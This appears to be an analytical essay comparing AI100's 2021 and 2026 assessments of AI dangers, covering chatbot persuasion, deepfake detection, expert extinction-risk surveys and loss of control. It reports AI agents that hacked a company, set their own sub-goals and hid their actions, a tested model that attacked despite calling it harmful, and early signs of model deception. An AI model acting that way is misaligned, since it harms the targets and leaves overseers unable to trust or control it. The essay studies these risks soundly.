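Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is a good argument about people who use a chatbot for recipes or homework, but it applies less to a fraudster's victim, who is already paying attention. Also, 1 point is not necessarily trivial in politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage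 point, although a view on one economic policy is easier to shift than a vote.

Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may help a little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that such a warning reduced the chatbot's effect on all 60 UK policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable reduction from a similar warning before conversations about conspiracy theories, and belief in the theories still fell by 9.1 points. However, the second study could easily have missed a 2-point reduction, because its margin of error allowed for one of up to about 6 points.

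### Telling fake from real

Most people are poor at spotting deepfakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people video clips with sound and recorded 63.3% accuracy on one set, rising to 68.0% on a second attempt after feedback. Participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. People do much better on some clips, and in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) they outperformed automated detectors but still missed nearly 30% of the fakes.

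The opposite error, taking a real video for a fake, matters just as much to the panel's fear about lost trust. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of the fakes and 79% of the real videos, and were equally confident about both. Half the clips in that test were fake. If someone with the same error rates watched 10,000 clips, of which 100 were fake, they would catch 72 fakes and wrongly reject 2,079 real clips, so about 29 of every 30 clips they called fake would be real. People are probably less suspicious at home than in a test that tells them to look for fakes. But a campaign that made them equally suspicious everywhere could do more to discredit real evidence than to expose fakes.

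### From an effect in an experiment to harm in society

The total effect of AI persuasion depends on how many people have such conversations as well as the effect of each one, and experiments fix that number by design. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under "enforced exposure". Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, argues that winning attention is the harder task. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is much smaller than one would expect from the price of generating text.

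Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that if every campaign had access to such powerful persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they are not. This is reasonable evidence against very large effects but weak evidence against small ones, since a shift of a point or two is hard to detect in an election result that has many other causes.

Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation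 before an election might therefore matter most in the final days. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated open conversations would accumulate or wear off.

The panel's largest claim, that disinformation undermines "any sense of objective truth", is the hardest to test. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick came close to testing it in 2020, when they showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The fake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues later ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans on politicians who dismiss true scandals as fake. The tactic won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but largely failed when it was a video. At least when those experiments ran, people had not stopped believing video evidence.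 A short experiment would not detect a decline in trust over years, and researchers running a longer one would struggle to find a control group that had never heard of deepfakes.

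## How expert concern changed from 2023 to 2026

The argument over whether the 2021 panel underrated loss of control has relied heavily on expert opinion, because researchers cannot study human extinction in a trial as they can a risk score or a chatbot. People often confuse the statements that experts signed with the probabilities they gave in surveys.

### Two public appeals

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to losing control of civilisation.

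The signatories included Vincent Conitzer and Peter Stone of AI100's Standing Committee. Stone told *Wired* that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential threats. He wanted people to have time to learn how such models could be used and misused before companies raced to build the next one. His signature is therefore evidence of concern about the speed of development, not of a belief that extinction was likely.

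In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that was harder to interpret in different ways. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jacobs (2023), then editor-in-chief of TIME, wrote that hundreds of leading AI scientists and chief executives had signed, including OpenAI's Sam Altman. The signatories also included Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on the 2021 panel; James Manyika of the Standing Committee; and Horvitz, who had proposed AI100. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

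Hadfield later set out a fuller position in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* paper with about 25 authors, including Sheila McIlraith, who now chairs the Standing Committee. The paper warned that companies were racing to build systems that act autonomously, and that this could end in an irreversible loss of human control. It called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

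Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who also sat on the 2021 panel, disagreed. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. She had published her main objection in the *New York Times* in 2019. Stuart Russell had imagined people telling a superintelligent machine to restore carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and the machine deciding to eliminate humanity. Mitchell argued that a machine so lacking in common sense would not be superintelligent, because general intelligence can't be separated from an understanding of human values and social life.

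The dispute is about whether a machine that understood what people want would therefore do it. Mitchell's argument is a strong answer to the worry that a machine will misread its instructions, but a weaker answer to the worry that it will understand them and pursue something else. The UK AI Security Institute's replayed test offers modest evidence that a machine can understand what people want and still not do it, since the model attacked despite often describing such an attack as harmful. That model was far from superintelligent, so Mitchell could reply that it lacked the kind of understanding she meant.

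Company leaders have continued to issue warnings. The Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons, although their firms sell the technology and might gain from rules that hold back smaller rivals.

### What researchers estimated

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

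| Survey | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | about 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

The median did not change, even though ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, but the expected date moved closer. The combined forecast in 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, and the 2023 forecast brought that forward to 2047. Researchers as a group had not become more pessimistic about the outcome, but they expected to face it 13 years sooner, which matters to whether a danger is "pressing".

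Small changes in wording had large effects on survey answers. AI Impacts asked some of the 2022 respondents how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

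Mitchell traced a popular claim to that question. In 2023, campaigners were telling audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. She pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2023 survey, largely fixed the problem of small samples. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But respondents were still self-selected, and only 15% of those invited replied. If 45% of respondents held this view, the share among everyone invited would be about 7% if none of the nonrespondents agreed and about 92% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the replies alone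 are not enough to determine the true share.

The 2023 survey also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The scenarios that most respondents thought warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern included:

- AI making false information, such as deepfakes, easy to spread (86%)
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
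- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsening economic inequality (71%)

The researchers ranked disinformation as their top concern, so the 2021 panel was in line with its field in including it. But SQ10 does not mention engineered viruses. The ranking measures concern, not observed harm, and the researchers answered shortly before the 2024 election year, when deepfakes had less effect than many people expected.

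Later surveys used different questions, so their results do not extend the series. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill people on a large scale or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

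Those figures look far more alarming than AI Impacts' 5%, but humanity would survive most such events. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave AI only a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave it 3%. In the later survey, however, superforecasters were slightly more worried than specialists about a terrible event that need not cause extinction.

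*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both familiar and catastrophic harms. It reports a Delphi study, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts were asked to rate the probability and severity of 24 risks over three rounds. Repeated rounds help participants correct careless answers, but they can also produce agreement through conformity. The first finding listed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is that many of the risks could have catastrophic outcomes.

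### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics of the 2023 appeals, including Blake Richards and colleagues in Noema that year, argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Richards and his colleagues also listed checkpoints on any path to extinction by a rogue AI, as warning signs that the risk had become pressing enough to prioritise. In their view, society can deal with present harms first because it would get a warning. That depends on people recognising the warning and having time to act on it.

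Brauner and Chan (2023) replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that both kinds of danger need discussion. The results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which Brauner also worked on, fit this position, since many respondents who gave extinction a real chance must also have been among the 86% concerned about false information.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. All participants then rated their concern about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not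 reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry throughout.

This is good evidence against the idea that one fear pushes out another because the public can only worry so much. But the critics were mainly concerned with regulators, funders and journalists, who do have fixed budgets. If an agency assigns three of its ten inspectors to test models for dangerous capabilities, it has seven left for hiring software, however worried its director is about both. Reading a few headlines also differs from following years of coverage, and the experiments measured what people said, not what they did.

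Events since then give the distraction argument only limited support. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that international conferences focused on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. If attention to existential risk had been the main obstacle to action on present harms, that turn should have helped. Instead, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including hiring software, in an amendment the European Commission had presented as relief for business. Commercial pressure seems to have been a greater obstacle, at least in that case.

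### The 2026 panel's answer

AI100's third panel published its report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the 12-person panel. Its members include Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, and Walsh had also served on the 2021 panel. AI100 gave the new panel the same standing questions, so readers can set its views beside SQ10. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reproduces the panel's 12 takeaways, most of which bear on danger:

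| Danger in SQ10 | Closest takeaway in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Techno-solutionism | None by name, but the public "has had little say" in how AI is developed and deployed |
| Biased decisions in policing, courts and hiring | "Existing ethical concerns require ever more attention" |
| Disinformation and deepfakes | Recordings are no longer inherently trustworthy as evidence |
| Discrimination in medicine | None by name |
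| Losing control of AI systems | Risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" |
| Machines that spy and kill | Military AI has become "a transformative force in active conflicts" |
| Not among SQ10's main dangers | Cybersecurity, and the concentration of advanced AI among a few US and Chinese actors |

The takeaways condense a whole report, with answers to twelve standing questions and two longer studies, so their order is not a ranking of dangers. A fairer comparison is with the short summary of SQ10 at the front of the 2021 report, which left out both loss of control and weapons. In 2026, the takeaways included weapons and the risks from science fiction, while courts, employers and hospitals were reduced to half a sentence about ethics.

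The panel wrote that these concerns need "ever more attention", so that half-sentence is not good news about bias. The Workday case also shows how little is settled about hiring software. Bias was the best-documented part of SQ10, with named systems and measured errors. Someone who read only the 2026 takeaways would not learn which people face discrimination, or from what kind of software.

#### Risks from science fiction

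The phrase about science fiction marks a clear change for AI100, because Grosz and Stone used the same words in 2018 to dismiss general-purpose AI. Constantin quotes Wooldridge as now saying that "powerful general purpose AI tools" have gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. The takeaway does not specify the risks, but loss of control is the most natural candidate because AI100's earlier authors had associated it with fiction.

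The 2021 panel may have given control one sentence because general AI seemed far away. If so, its emphasis depended partly on a forecast that now looks wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) describes a talk in which Wooldridge revisited the panel's predictions and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far developers could get by scaling up the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Norvig had gone further in October 2023, when he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in an essay that artificial general intelligence had already arrived.

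People can accept that AI has become general without fearing extinction. Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote Richards' essay calling for extinction to be treated as a lower priority. People who agree about what AI can do still disagree about whether it would acquire harmful goals and whether people could stop it if it did.

Experts outside the new panel also changed their tone. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, describing some concerns as "only theoretical until this year". His examples included early signs of deception and of models recognising their situation. In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel issued a brief on losing human control of AI agents. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that the brief drew on a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked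 the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had set dangerous sub-goals of their own and tried to hide what they had done. These judgements are better grounded than the survey estimates because they rest on observed behaviour, but that behaviour falls well short of a permanent loss of control.

#### Cybersecurity and weapons

Cybersecurity is the largest addition. The panel calls it a major area of risk for the abuse of AI and "a possible area in which powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". The second description was already too cautious when the report appeared, because AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems that summer. The panel warns, in a line Constantin quotes, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

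The 2021 panel could have included AI-assisted hacking but did not. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a widely read report by 26 authors, had made digital security one of its three main subjects and predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that had needed skilled people. Because the danger was foreseeable, its omission counts against SQ10.

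The 2026 panel overstates how much has changed in military AI. It writes that the technology has gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to a force in real wars. But in March 2021, six months before SQ10 appeared, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The investigators did not establish that the drones had killed anyone on their own. SQ10 also called machines that kill at scale a "particularly visible danger", which suggests that the 2021 panel did not consider them speculative. The change has been in the scale of use, which makes that panel's decision to move on to "subtler dangers" look less wise.

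#### Trust in recordings

The two panels make different claims about deepfakes. The 2021 panel made a psychological claim, that people would lose their sense of an objective truth. The 2026 panel writes that AI has ended the "century-old assumption" that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy. This is mainly a claim about what recordings can prove, and it could be true even if most viewers still believed everything they saw.

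The newer claim is easier to support. People identify deepfakes about as accurately as they would by guessing, so a court or newsroom can no longer accept a video just because it looks real, and needs to know who made it and who has handled it since. The evidence for a general collapse of belief is much weaker, as the experiments on politicians who dismiss real videos suggest. "Inherently" is still too strong for the past, because people faked photographs long before AI, although doing so convincingly took skill and time.

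#### "Handoverism" and techno-solutionism

The warning about techno-solutionism, which the 2021 panel put first, does not appear in any of the takeaways. A related idea appeared on 18 November in a *Financial Times* article on the dangers of AI "handoverism". According to Stanford HAI's summary, the new report's authors argue that deploying AI "must be seen as a collective choice, not a technological inevitability", and that society has to stay in the loop. This fits their finding that AI is reshaping billions of lives while the public has little say.

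Both warnings concern people who give decisions to machines without asking whether they should. But techno-solutionism is a mistake about what a technology can do, so the objection to it weakens as the technology improves. Suppose an employer's software picked better staff than any recruiter and treated every group fairly. The employer would not have made that mistake, but applicants might still object that nobody had asked them whether a machine should judge them. The 2026 warning covers that case, so it repeats only part of the older one and adds a concern about consent that better software would not remove.
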